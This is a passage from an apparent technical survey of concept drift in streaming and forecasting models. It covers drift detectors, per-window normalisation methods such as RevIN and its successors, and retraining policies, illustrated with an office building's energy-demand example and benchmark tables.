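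ADWIN only compares averages. If a room's temperature alternates between 19 and 21 °C, and later between 15 and 25 °C, the average is 20 °C throughout and ADWIN finds nothing. KSWIN, which *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) introduced, compares whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the latest r values and draws r others at random from the older part of its window. For every level, it calculates the share of values at or below that level in each sample. The largest gap between the two shares is the test distance, and KSWIN raises an alarm if

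distance > √(−ln α / r)

where α is the significance level. With r = 30 and α = 0.001, the threshold is 0.48. The room's wider swings would just pass it, because half of the new values and none of the old ones are at or below 15 °C. With r = 300 the threshold falls to 0.15, but the recent sample then takes ten times as long to fill with new values.

### Looking at the inputs alone

ADWIN and KSWIN can also monitor the model's inputs, which requires no labels. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of readings, such as this month's and the archive's, could plausibly come from the same distribution. Testing each input separately misses changes in how inputs relate to each other. For example, hot days may become humid instead of dry while temperature and humidity each keep their old distributions.

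Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones. If it succeeds, the rows differ. Khan and Sadaoui describe a detector of this kind, D3, which raises an alarm when the classifier's AUC passes a threshold. They note that D3 finds only differences that a linear boundary can separate. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

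Change-point methods look for the moment at which a series changed. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which grew out of factory quality control and dates from a 1954 article by Ewan Page. It adds up how far the readings lie above their normal mean μ:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − μ − k)

The allowance k keeps small deviations from increasing the sum S, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum tracks deviations below the mean. The Page–Hinkley test is a variant that estimates the mean from the stream as data arrive.

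Suppose the manager subtracts a nearby weather station's temperature from the roof sensor's. The difference normally averages 0 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the manager sets k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the sensor starts to read one degree too high, the sum grows by about half a degree per reading and reaches the limit after about ten readings. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, false alarms occur about once every 465 readings. Lowering h to 4 shortens the delay to about eight readings but increases false alarms to about one every 168 readings.

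This is far faster than ADWIN on the raw temperatures, mainly because subtracting the weather station's reading removes most of the variation, and partly because the manager knows the normal mean in advance. Methods that analyse a complete series afterwards can often date a change more accurately, but they can't provide a warning at the time.

### What the inputs cannot reveal

When the owner insulates the office building, the demand at a given temperature changes but the distribution of temperatures does not. A detector that monitors only temperature is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm as if nothing had happened, and collecting more temperature readings does not help. No detector that uses only P(X) can find a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) the same.

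An input detector can just as easily raise a false alarm. A heatwave sets it off, even though a model with the right demand curve remains accurate. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) notes that using KSWIN to find concept drift assumes that any change in P(X) also changes P(Y|X). That assumption fails every year in a building with ordinary seasons.

Error-based detectors are closer to what the operator cares about, but errors can also mislead. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) gives a simulated example in which the true relation changes at a constant speed while the model's error falls, because the model started far from the truth and is still approaching it. An error detector would miss this drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) treats detecting a change in P(Y|X) and detecting any change as very different problems, and notes that most research concerns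 abrupt changes in P(Y|X).

### Readings that depend on one another

ADWIN's guarantee assumes independent values, but sensor values are rarely independent. For example, a model that is wrong at 9 o'clock because of unusual weather will probably be wrong at 10 o'clock too.

If the two halves of 500 values each in the earlier example have a constant error rate of 20% and the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.025. The threshold of 0.17 is then almost seven standard deviations away. If consecutive errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically with the distance between errors, the standard deviation rises to 0.11, and the difference passes the threshold about 12% of the time although nothing has changed. This is the false alarm rate for a single split, whereas δ = 0.002 was supposed to keep the rate for all splits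 together below 0.2%.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 64% chance of raising at least one across 20 independent batches. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) notes that overlapping windows make this problem worse, and that a rate of one false alarm per 100 observations may look low in an experiment but be too high in use. For an hourly sensor, that rate means a false alarm about every four days.

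Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that the usual notion of stationarity is unsuited to dependent streams, and propose other definitions. In practice, one can forecast each reading from the previous ones and monitor the forecast errors, which are usually much less correlated than the readings themselves. Monitoring daily averages also helps, but detection takes longer because each day supplies only one value.

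Seasonal changes can trigger alarms that correctly detect a shift in the readings but don't help the operator. If the manager starts ADWIN on hourly roof temperatures at the beginning of February, the window could hold 3,600 readings by the end of June. The threshold for the difference between the means of two equal halves is then 0.094, or 5.6 °C. In a climate with cold winters, the later half is typically warmer by more than that. ADWIN therefore drops winter readings that the manager will need again in December, even though the sensor and the building haven't changed.

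KSWIN has this problem too. In *LE3D*, Mavromatis, Sanchez-Mompo and colleagues (2022) found that it gave many false positives on periodic data when its window was large. KSWIN's inventors describe the opposite failure, in which the detector happens to sample a recurring stream at the same phase every time and finds no change. Comparing this April with last April avoids both errors, but requires at least a year of archived data.

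### When the labels arrive late

An error detector can't check a prediction until the correct answer, or label, is known. For a forecaster the wait is at least the forecast horizon, so a forecast of tomorrow's demand can't be checked until tomorrow. Other tasks have longer waits, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of card fraud, which takes weeks to confirm. In lending, some labels never arrive, because the lender only learns whether accepted applicants repay. The wait for labels adds to the detector's own delay. If an alarm needs 215 labelled cases and labels take six weeks, the alarm comes six weeks after the 215th case.

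Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities in place of labels that have not yet arrived. If the model gives an hour an 80% chance of being a peak hour, the hour counts as 0.8 of a peak hour and 0.2 of an ordinary one. The bias of this estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, meaning whether events given an 80% chance occur 80% of the time. Concept drift tends to ruin calibration, so the estimate is least reliable during drift, when the operator most needs it. In their experiments, the correction recovered recall in some real settings and was only partly successful for other measures.

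Even when labels arrive promptly, the error rate can mislead if the mix of classes changes. Suppose the manager's model flags 60% of true peak hours (its recall) and leaves 95% of ordinary hours unflagged (its specificity). If 5% of hours are peak hours, its error rate is 6.8%. In a cold spell with 30% peak hours, the error rate is 15.5%, though recall and specificity have not changed. An error-rate detector may raise an alarm, but the change is label shift, so reweighting the model's output is enough. Prati and de Faria monitor recall and specificity directly. With a separate memory for each class, their detector raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors based on the error rate.

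### Detectors in benchmark tests

Measuring a detector's delay and false alarms requires streams with known changes, which are usually artificial. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* how much the results depend on the model whose errors the detector monitors. They ran detectors on one artificial stream with gradual changes, using the errors of naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and of a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive).

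| Detector and model | Average examples between false alarms | Average delay in examples | Share of changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM, naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| DDM, Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| ADWIN, naive Bayes | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| ADWIN, Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |

With naive Bayes, DDM rarely raised a false alarm but missed most changes. With the tree, it detected changes much faster but raised false alarms about 170 times as often. The delays cover only the changes a detector found, so a detector that misses the hard ones can look fast.

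Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 streams, some artificial and some real, with one simple classifier in nine configurations. ADWIN found the largest share of changes but was among the detectors most prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. All ran at default settings, so tuning might change the ranking. An earlier comparison, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), found that error-based detectors gave false alarms when changes were spread over a long period. Detectors that compare data distributions coped better with slow change but did worse overall, with many false alarms on categorical inputs.

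Khan and Sadaoui evaluated 15 learner-based methods, which rely on a model's predictions. Five apply control limits to the errors, six compare windows, and four are ensembles that reweight or replace their members. The tests used six artificial streams of 40,000 examples with three changes each, a stream of electricity prices and a stream of network traffic containing attacks. Every method kept its default settings, with a window of 50 examples, and the score was the classifier's AUC. These are the results with Hoeffding trees:

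| Method | Abrupt changes | Gradual changes | Electricity | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors with control limits | 0.58–0.69 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Six detectors that compare windows | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy updated ensemble | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The ensembles did best, although the forest that scored highest on the artificial streams was the worst method on the network traffic. The choice among the other eleven detectors made little difference. On four of the six artificial streams, almost all of them scored between 0.47 and 0.57, close to guessing, while the forest scored at least 0.96. The data were therefore learnable, and the low scores may come from how the single models retrained after an alarm rather than from the alarms themselves. The forest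 also uses a drift detector for each tree, so its success is not evidence against detection.

This evaluation cannot show whether detection helped, because it has no run without a detector and does not measure detection delays or count false alarms. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) argues that a classifier's accuracy is not a reliable measure of a detector's quality, and the same caution applies to AUC.

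### A test on networked sensors

Mavromatis and colleagues built a detector for low-cost networked sensors, whose data has no labels. ADWIN, Page–Hinkley and KSWIN each monitor the raw stream, and the system reports a drift if at least two of the three agree within a recent window. Devices then compare results, as with the second thermometer in the office example. The system treats a drift shared by sensors in the same room as natural, such as a warmer afternoon, and flags a drift in only one sensor as a possible fault or tampering.

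The researchers recorded a week of data from eight devices in a Bristol office. They used the mean and variance of the temperature, humidity and pressure readings to generate artificial streams of 40 stretches, each with 500 to 1,500 readings. Each stretch after the first was equally likely to be normal, drift steadily or jump to a new level. Averaged over 1,000 experiments, the F1 score of the three detectors combined reached 97% for large drifts and stayed above 83% for smaller ones, better than any of them alone. A competing method that learns from labels scored 99.8% when it received the true label of every sample, and about 32% when it did not.

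The voting clearly helped, but the test was easier than real use. The simulated noise was independent from one reading to the next and had no daily cycle, so the test left out the two properties of sensor data that cause most false alarms. About two thirds of the stretches contained a drift, so a system that always raised an alarm would have been right about two thirds of the time. In a real office, drifts are rare, so false alarms could outnumber them even at a low false-alarm rate.

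### "Same as last time"

The electricity price data that Gama and colleagues used became a standard test for methods that adapt to drift. It contains 45,312 half-hour periods from 1996 to 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) tested a predictor that always repeats the previous label. This predictor was right 85.3% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if the labels were independent, because the price stays above or below its average for long stretches.

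| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging | 88.6% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding option tree | 86.7% |
| Same as last time | 85.3% |
| Single classifier with EDDM, a variant of DDM | 84.9% |
| Bagging with ADWIN | 84.5% |
| Single classifier with DDM | 82.7% |
| Naive Bayes without adaptation | 74.2% |

Only two of the 12 methods that Žliobaitė ran beat the naive predictor. Six of 17 results from other publications also beat it, one of them on a subset of the data.

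Žliobaitė also explains why a drift detector that raises alarms at random can look good on this stream. The example is a model that always predicts the most common label since its last restart, and each alarm restarts it. With no restarts, it is right 58% of the time, the share of "down" labels. With a restart after every example, it becomes the naive predictor and is right 85% of the time. In between, accuracy rises with the number of random alarms, even though they are unrelated to drift.

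The detector in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) clearly improved accuracy on the electricity stream, with a classifier that ignored autocorrelation and seasonal trends. Frequent restarts alone could have produced some of that gain, so it is hard to tell how much came from detecting real changes. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) found the same pattern more widely, with detectors that fire more often tending to score better, up to a point, apparently because they retrain the model on recent data more often. Žliobaitė recommends that anyone who reports accuracy on a stream like the electricity one also report at least the naive predictor's score.

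## What does normalising each input window fix, and what does it lose?

The detectors in the previous section raise an alarm after a series has moved, and someone then has to retrain the model. As a precaution that takes less work, most recent neural forecasters also rescale every lookback window to a common level and spread, so that when a series moves from 10 to 20, the network still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

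### Reversible instance normalisation, step by step

The standard method is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. It wraps around any forecaster f:

1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the lookback window.
2. Subtract μ from every value in the window and divide by σ.
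3. Let f forecast the horizon from the normalised window.
4. Multiply the forecast by σ and add μ.

The forecast is σ · f((x − μ)/σ) + μ, where x is the input window, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and f is the network. The older practice, standard normalisation, uses a single mean and standard deviation from the whole training set, so if a series shifts to a new level after training, the network receives values unlike those it was trained on.

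Suppose the office building's overnight demand alternated between 9 and 11 kilowatts until the new tenants moved in, and has alternated between 19 and 21 since then.

| | Archive | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 19, 21, 19, 21 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 10 and 1 | 20 and 1 |
| Normalised window | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Forecast by f | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Forecast after step 4 | 9, 11 | 19, 21 |

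Without normalisation, a network could learn either to repeat the value from two hours earlier or to subtract the latest value from 20, since both rules fit the archive perfectly. Today the first rule gives the correct 19 kilowatts, but the second gives −1. In normalised data, the second rule becomes "reverse the sign of the latest value", which also gives 19 once the normalisation is undone.

This makes the archive usable again. When the manager wanted to estimate the new mean, the offset between the old and new levels limited how much the archive could help, however long it was. With RevIN, the level comes from the current window, and the network only has to learn the pattern around it from the archive. The same holds for a change of scale, since 18, 22, 18, 22 also normalises to −1, 1, −1, 1.

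Normalising also removes steady sensor errors from the input. If the roof sensor reads two degrees too high throughout a window, the normalised window is the same as for an accurate sensor. Step 4 then adds the two degrees back, so the final forecast is of the sensor's reading, not the true temperature.

### What the network no longer receives

Normalising makes the two windows in the table identical, which loses useful information if the level helps to predict what follows. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that saturates. Suppose the office building's cooling plant can draw at most 24 kilowatts. After 6, 8, 10, 12 the next value is 14, but after 18, 20, 22, 24 it is 24 again. Both windows normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, so the network has to give the same normalised output for both. If they are equally common in the archive, the output with the lowest squared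 error becomes forecasts of 13 and 25 kilowatts when the normalisation is reversed. Each forecast is wrong by 1 kilowatt, and more data would not reduce the error.

Normalisation can create concept drift where there was none. In the manager's demand curve, one extra degree lowers demand from 60 to 56.2 kilowatts at 8 °C and raises it from 60 to 64.2 at 28 °C. A model that receives the actual temperature can learn one curve for the whole year. If it receives only normalised temperatures, a warming trend in January looks like one in July, so the same input should lead it to predict falling demand in January and rising demand in July.

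Normalising each window also removes differences in level and scale between channels, because the official *RevIN* code computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel separately. This suits a forecaster that predicts each channel's own future, but it would be a poor choice for an electronic nose, which relies on those differences.

### When the horizon has a different level

Step 4 gives the forecast the mean and spread of the lookback window. If the horizon has a different mean, the network must produce the difference, in units of the window's standard deviation. Suppose a window covers only a weekend, when demand averages 10 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 1, and Monday's demand averages 30. The network's output must then average (30 − 10)/1 = 20. If the next weekend has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the same Monday demand requires an average output of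 40.

A lookback window of a whole week would avoid this problem. But according to Berthelier and colleagues, the reasoning behind RevIN depends on a fixed relation between the statistics of the window and those of the horizon, which real datasets rarely have.

Dish-TS, a method from 2023, does not assume that the forecast has the same level and spread as the input window. One small network estimates the level and spread to remove from the input, and another predicts the level and spread to restore to the forecast. In the weekend example, the second network should learn to restore a level of 30. SAN, also from 2023, cuts the window into slices, normalises each one separately, and predicts the statistics of future slices from those of past ones.

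*APT* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on six common benchmarks. Electricity covers the consumption of several hundred customers, ETTh1 and ETTh2 cover electricity transformers in China, Exchange covers daily exchange rates, Traffic covers road occupancy measured by sensors in the San Francisco area, and Weather covers meteorological measurements. The table gives the mean squared error of iTransformer, a widely used forecasting model, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps.

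| Dataset | No window normalisation | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| ETTh1 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.513 | 0.477 |
| ETTh2 | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.587 | 0.418 |
| Exchange | 0.783 | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.499 |
| Traffic | 0.986 | 0.412 | 0.429 | 0.427 |
| Weather | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.258 | 0.228 |

RevIN is the simplest of the three methods, but it beat Dish-TS on all six datasets and came close to SAN. Predicting the horizon's level is a large part of the original forecasting problem, and the extra network has to learn to do this from an archive in which the levels were different. Dish-TS also needs careful regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the predicted statistics near the true ones.

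### Giving the level back to the network

Non-stationary Transformers (2022) keeps RevIN's scaling of the input and output but returns the removed information inside the network. The method applies to transformers, whose attention layers compute how much each moment in the window should influence each other moment. The paper reports that after normalisation, these attention scores became nearly the same for quite different series, a problem it calls over-stationarisation. To counter this, the method adds small networks that take the raw window together with its mean and standard deviation, and use them to rescale and shift the attention scores.

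With the mean available again, the network could in principle distinguish the cooling plant's two windows. But the level is then an input again, and a level of 20 is outside the training range of an archive recorded at 10. The method also works only for networks with attention. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it was about as accurate as RevIN. Its errors on four datasets were 0.781, 0.484, 0.086 and 0.203, compared with 0.815, 0.475, 0.085 and 0.205 for RevIN.

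### Frequencies and outliers

Two windows can have the same mean and standard deviation and still differ in rhythm, for example if one repeats every day and the other every 12 hours. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TIFO*, therefore work with frequencies:

1. Split every training window into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform, and record the amplitude of each wave.
2. For each frequency, divide the average amplitude across all training windows by its standard deviation. A daily wave with an amplitude of 6 ± 1 scores 6, and an erratic one with 2 ± 4 scores 0.5.
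3. Let two small networks turn these scores into weights, and train them together with the forecaster.
4. Multiply the waves of each new window by the weights, add them up again, and pass the result to the forecaster.

The method is meant to strengthen cycles that were steady throughout the training data and weaken the others. But it scores each cycle from the training data alone, so a cycle that was steady for years keeps its high score after the office switches to night shifts.

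On ETTm2, a set of electrical transformer measurements taken every 15 minutes, iTransformer's error was 0.633 without window normalisation, 0.294 with RevIN and 0.283 with TIFO. TIFO's headline 55% cut is measured against the error without normalisation. Across the seven datasets, TIFO's error was 1% to 18% lower than RevIN's with iTransformer and 11% to 40% lower with DLinear, a simple linear forecaster. With DLinear, SAN did better than TIFO on three of the seven.

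A more basic weakness of RevIN is its sensitivity to outliers. If a faulty reading turns the window 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, 11 into 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, 110, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 33. The normal readings then differ by 0.06 after normalisation instead of 2, so the pattern nearly vanishes. Some later methods use the median (10) and the median distance from it (1) instead, because the fault doesn't change them. In almost constant windows, RevIN magnifies small variations because it divides by a number close to zero. Berthelier and colleagues removed stretches of constant data, which came from missing values recorded as zeros, before they trained any model.

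Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, also change the shape of the distribution. Subtracting one number and dividing by another leaves rare extremes just as extreme relative to the rest, so they use a curve instead:

z = ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median)/(median distance from the median))

δ and ε control how strongly the curve compresses extremes and corrects for skewness. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, values of 1, 10 and 100 median distances become 0.9, 3.0 and 5.3. When Zhang and Xiao trained δ and ε along with the forecaster, the curve went back to an almost straight line within a few passes through the data. They attribute this to the network's ability to compensate for any such reshaping, so they fix both numbers before training and choose them by validation error.

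Across 90 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon, this did better than RevIN, SAN and Dish-TS, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴. The small p-value means that the improvement was consistent, but not necessarily large.

### A reassessment of RevIN in 2026

Kim and colleagues presented RevIN as a remedy for distribution shift. Berthelier and colleagues dispute this in their March 2026 study and distinguish three kinds of shift. In a temporal shift, the input windows change between the training period and the test period. In a spatial shift, the model is used on sensors or customers that were not in the training data. In a conditional shift, similar input windows are followed by different future values. The first two are forms of covariate shift, and the third is concept drift.

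To see which of these shifts RevIN handles, they trained PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments, with different parts of RevIN switched off. They tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors it had not trained on. The table shows the mean squared error when the model predicts one day from the previous week. Errors can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | No normalisation | Standard normalisation | RevIN | RevIN without affine layer | Same, with loss on normalised values |
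|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

RevIN reduced the error on the Electricity dataset by a factor of 25 compared with standard normalisation. Much of that gain came from handling the spatial shift, because the customers differ greatly in size. For customers in the training data, where only the dates were new, the error fell from 20.56 to 8.52.

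The original method includes an affine layer, which multiplies the normalised window by a learned number, adds another, and undoes both steps after the forecast. Removing it made no difference, and Li and colleagues found the same with four other forecasters. The layer cannot correct for a difference between the window and the horizon, because its second step exactly reverses its first and the network still has to produce the difference. Berthelier and colleagues tried a separate correction after the forecast for each group of customers. This lowered the error by 15% on artificial data with a constant difference, if it started from the right values, but it did not work on real data, where the difference kept changing.

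The method in the last column changes how the model trains. RevIN normally computes the training error after step 4, in the original units. Suppose one window has a standard deviation of 100 kilowatts and another has 1 kilowatt, and each forecast is off by a tenth of its window's standard deviation. The squared errors are 100 and 0.01, so the large customer's window counts 10,000 times as much in training. The two errors are equal if they are computed before step 4. Moving the calculation before step 4 gave better models on average, even when the test used the original units.

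On Traffic, RevIN did worse than standard normalisation for every window and horizon length, and the same was true with DLinear. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that RevIN made the training and test windows less alike, since a measured distance between them rose from 0.32 to 0.92. That explanation is doubtful, because the distance depends on the units of the data and standard normalisation raised it further, to 1.39. A simpler explanation is that road traffic changed little between the two periods, so each window's level was still useful and RevIN discarded it.

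Other results for Traffic conflict with this one. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, RevIN more than halved iTransformer's error on the dataset, as the earlier table shows. It also helped a second forecaster, made no difference to a third and slightly harmed a fourth. Whether normalising each window helps on a steady series seems to depend on the forecaster, so anyone with such data would need to test with and without it.

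RevIN does not address the conditional shift. If similar windows precede different horizons, they still do so after normalisation, which may also make windows that used to differ in level hard to tell apart.

### A method for concept drift

Zhao and colleagues' ShifTS method, published in 2026, addresses this remaining shift when other series accompany the target, such as temperature alongside the office building's demand. A forecaster usually receives only past values of these series, yet tomorrow's demand depends mainly on tomorrow's temperature. Yesterday's temperature is a good substitute only in settled weather, so the relation between past temperature and future demand appears to drift even though the building behaves as before.

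The future temperature is available in the archive, though not when the model is in use. ShifTS makes use of it during training:

1. Normalise the windows with RevIN.
2. Join the past and future of each accompanying series, and cut the result into overlapping slices as long as the horizon. With 96 past and 96 future values, this gives 97 slices, each with a different time lag to the target.
3. Learn a weight for each slice, set weights below the average to zero, and add up the weighted slices. The weights are the same for all dates, so a slice keeps a high weight only if it helps throughout the archive.
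4. Train the forecaster to predict this weighted sum as well as the target, from past values alone.
5. Let a small network turn the predicted sum into a correction to the target forecast, then reverse the normalisation.

Once trained, the model needs only past values, because it predicts the weighted sum itself. The sum should be easier to predict than the full future of every series.

ShifTS cut the error of Crossformer, an older transformer without window normalisation, by 54% to 82% on six datasets. The next table shows how much of this reduction came from RevIN. The influenza data are weekly counts of patients with flu-like illness. Invariant risk minimisation, a general method for concept drift, looks for relations that hold in several environments. Time series have no labelled environments, so Zhao and colleagues used equal stretches of the training period as environments.

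| Mean squared error with Crossformer | Influenza | Exchange | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method for shift | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| Invariant risk minimisation and RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| ShifTS, including RevIN | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

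RevIN alone accounts for at least about 95% of the improvement on each dataset. ShifTS had a lower error than RevIN by 18% on influenza, 11% on ETTh1, 5% on ETTh2 and 1% on Exchange. On Exchange, SAN was clearly better, and replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS gave the best result, 0.407. Newer forecasters that already normalise their windows are a fairer test of what ShifTS adds. Its average gain across the six datasets was 5% to 15% for iTransformer and 5% to 21% for PatchTST.

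These gains were larger on datasets where the accompanying series carried more information about the target over the horizon, which fits a mechanism that helps with drift caused by missing inputs. But if the owner insulates the building, even the relation between tomorrow's temperature and tomorrow's demand changes, and the weights that ShifTS learned from the archive would fit the building as it was before. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of how much the method reduces the error.

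### Using the clock

Li and colleagues' method, APT, replaces RevIN's affine layer with one that depends on the date. It looks up the time of day and the day of the week at the start of the lookback window and at the end of the horizon. Small networks use these to compute the scale and shift that the layer applies to the normalised window. Two windows that are identical after normalisation can therefore give the forecaster different inputs if one comes from a Sunday night and the other from a Monday morning. To handle rare combinations of hour and day, APT represents each combination as a mixture of a small set of learned typical cases, 30 of them for hourly data.

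With iTransformer and RevIN, the addition lowered the error from 0.485 to 0.441 on ETTh1, from 0.421 to 0.393 on ETTh2 and from 0.468 to 0.416 on Exchange. The error changed little on the other three datasets. The one large failure with RevIN was on ETTh2, where the squared error of SparseTSF, a small forecaster, rose by 18%. Its average absolute error hardly changed, so a few large mistakes or a misprint may explain the rise.

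The time of day and day of the week can replace the lost level only where the level depends on them. They would help with the weekend window, since the network could learn that a Monday comes next. They would help less with the cooling plant, which reaches its ceiling on hot afternoons but not on mild ones. They also take the same values in January and July, so the layer gives the forecaster no information about whether a warmer day will raise or lower demand.

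## How can a model keep up as the data change?

Normalising the inputs does not help once the relation between inputs and targets has changed. After the owner insulates the office building, the manager has to change the model. The manager can retrain it without the old records, give those records less weight, select the past periods that resemble the present, or keep the old model and train a small correction for it. These options differ in how many fresh labels and how much computing they need, and in how quickly they adapt to a change.

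### Discarding old data

The sliding-window method retrains the model at regular intervals on only the latest W readings. It needs no drift detector, and its memory use and the time for each retraining stay the same however long the record grows. However, W is hard to choose without knowing how fast the data are drifting.

*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) tests windows of 100, 500, 800, 1,000 and 2,000 readings on a data stream that changes partway through. The model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each reading and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it trains almost entirely on normal readings, it reconstructs anomalies badly, so it can flag readings with large reconstruction errors without needing labeled data.

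Before the change, window length made little difference. Afterwards, the model with 2,000 readings recovered more slowly than the one with 100 but ended with a higher score. The 1,000-reading window came second, clearly behind the longest one, but recovered much sooner. A long window keeps outdated readings for longer, but once they drop out, the model has more new ones to learn from. In this method, a model also updates only once per window length, so the update schedule may explain part of the slow recovery.

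A restart after an alarm discards everything at once. The same method does this with ten autoencoders, each with its own drift detector:

1. Each detector compares the latest 200 or so reconstruction errors with a reference set of the same size, using a test based on their ranks.
2. If the p-value of any detector falls below 0.01, the system gives a warning and starts to store new readings.
3. If no detector's p-value falls below 0.001 within the next 100 readings, the system treats the warning as false and empties the store.
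4. If all ten detectors reach that level, the system deletes all ten models and trains new ones on the stored readings.

In the two streams that Li, Malialis and colleagues examined closely, the alarm followed the warning by about ten readings. The score was zero between the change and the alarm because the old models flagged the new normal readings as anomalies. After two more updates, the score returned to about its earlier level.

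A false alarm hurts detection because it replaces models that had learned from thousands of readings with new ones that start from a handful. With a single detector instead of ten, each of two test streams had one false alarm, after which the score, which combines the detection rates for anomalies and normal readings, dropped noticeably. On a stream of digit images, ten models needed 42 megabytes instead of the 4.2 needed by one, and retraining after an alarm took 8.5 seconds instead of 1.1, but they raised the score from 0.70 to 0.80.

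### Keeping the history after an alarm

Old data can be kept after an alarm signals that the data have changed. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) compared discarding old data with keeping it in simulations of a radio link that has no time to resend a failed message. The transmitter needs an upper limit on interference in the next moment that holds 99% of the time. If the limit is too low, messages fail, and if it is too high, the link wastes capacity.

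The predictor sorts the current interference into 15 levels and estimates a separate limit for each, based on what followed that level in the past. It sets the boundaries so that each level covers a chosen share of the training data. When more transmitters start to interfere, most readings land in the top few levels, so the predictor treats very different situations alike. More data cannot solve this while the boundaries stay fixed. But starting over with only new data leaves too few extreme readings to estimate a 99% limit, since a training window of 1,000 readings contains only about two per level.

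The method therefore replaces the boundaries and keeps the readings:

1. A detector of the CUSUM type monitors the sequence of levels and estimates when a change began.
2. After a confirmed change, the method sets new boundaries from the readings since that moment, if there are at least 400 of them.
3. It sorts all stored readings into the new levels.
4. It keeps the newest 1,000 readings in each level and estimates the limits again.

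The table compares this with other policies after a change. Each cell gives the share of moments when interference stayed below the predicted limit (the target is 99%) and the capacity used relative to a predictor that knows the next value.

| Policy | Five more transmitters | Slow rise to three times the level | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 74.6%, 1.05 | 59.4%, 0.92 | 96.5%, 1.18 |
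| Refit on all data, old boundaries | 98.5%, 1.27 | 96.4%, 1.42 | 98.7%, 1.20 |
| New boundaries, discard history | 97.5%, 1.19 | 96.2%, 1.23 | 97.4%, 1.20 |
| New boundaries, retain history | 98.6%, 1.20 | 97.3%, 1.24 | 98.7%, 1.21 |

The policy that retained its history did better in every column than the one that discarded it, at almost the same capacity. The difference was largest just after the change. When the five transmitters joined, the discarding policy briefly fell to 87%, compared with 96% for the retaining policy. The last column shows the effect of false alarms, which occurred about five times per run. Each false alarm made the discarding policy delete its readings, while the retaining policy only had to redraw its boundaries.

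These detector-driven policies all used the same detector. Its median delay was 200 to 370 readings for abrupt jumps in interference and 1,500 to 1,850 for the slow rise and for changes in how often the transmitters were active. It missed the change entirely in about a quarter of the runs with changes in activity.

The best amount of history depended on the direction of the change. During the slow rise, coverage was higher with 133 stored readings per level (97.6%) than with unlimited storage (96.5%). After transmitters left, unlimited storage raised coverage from 97.5% to 99.3%, because the old, higher readings made the predictor more cautious. The result probably depends heavily on the 99% target, since a recent sample is least reliable for rare events. A manager who only needs the average demand of an insulated building would gain less from old records.

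### Weights and combinations

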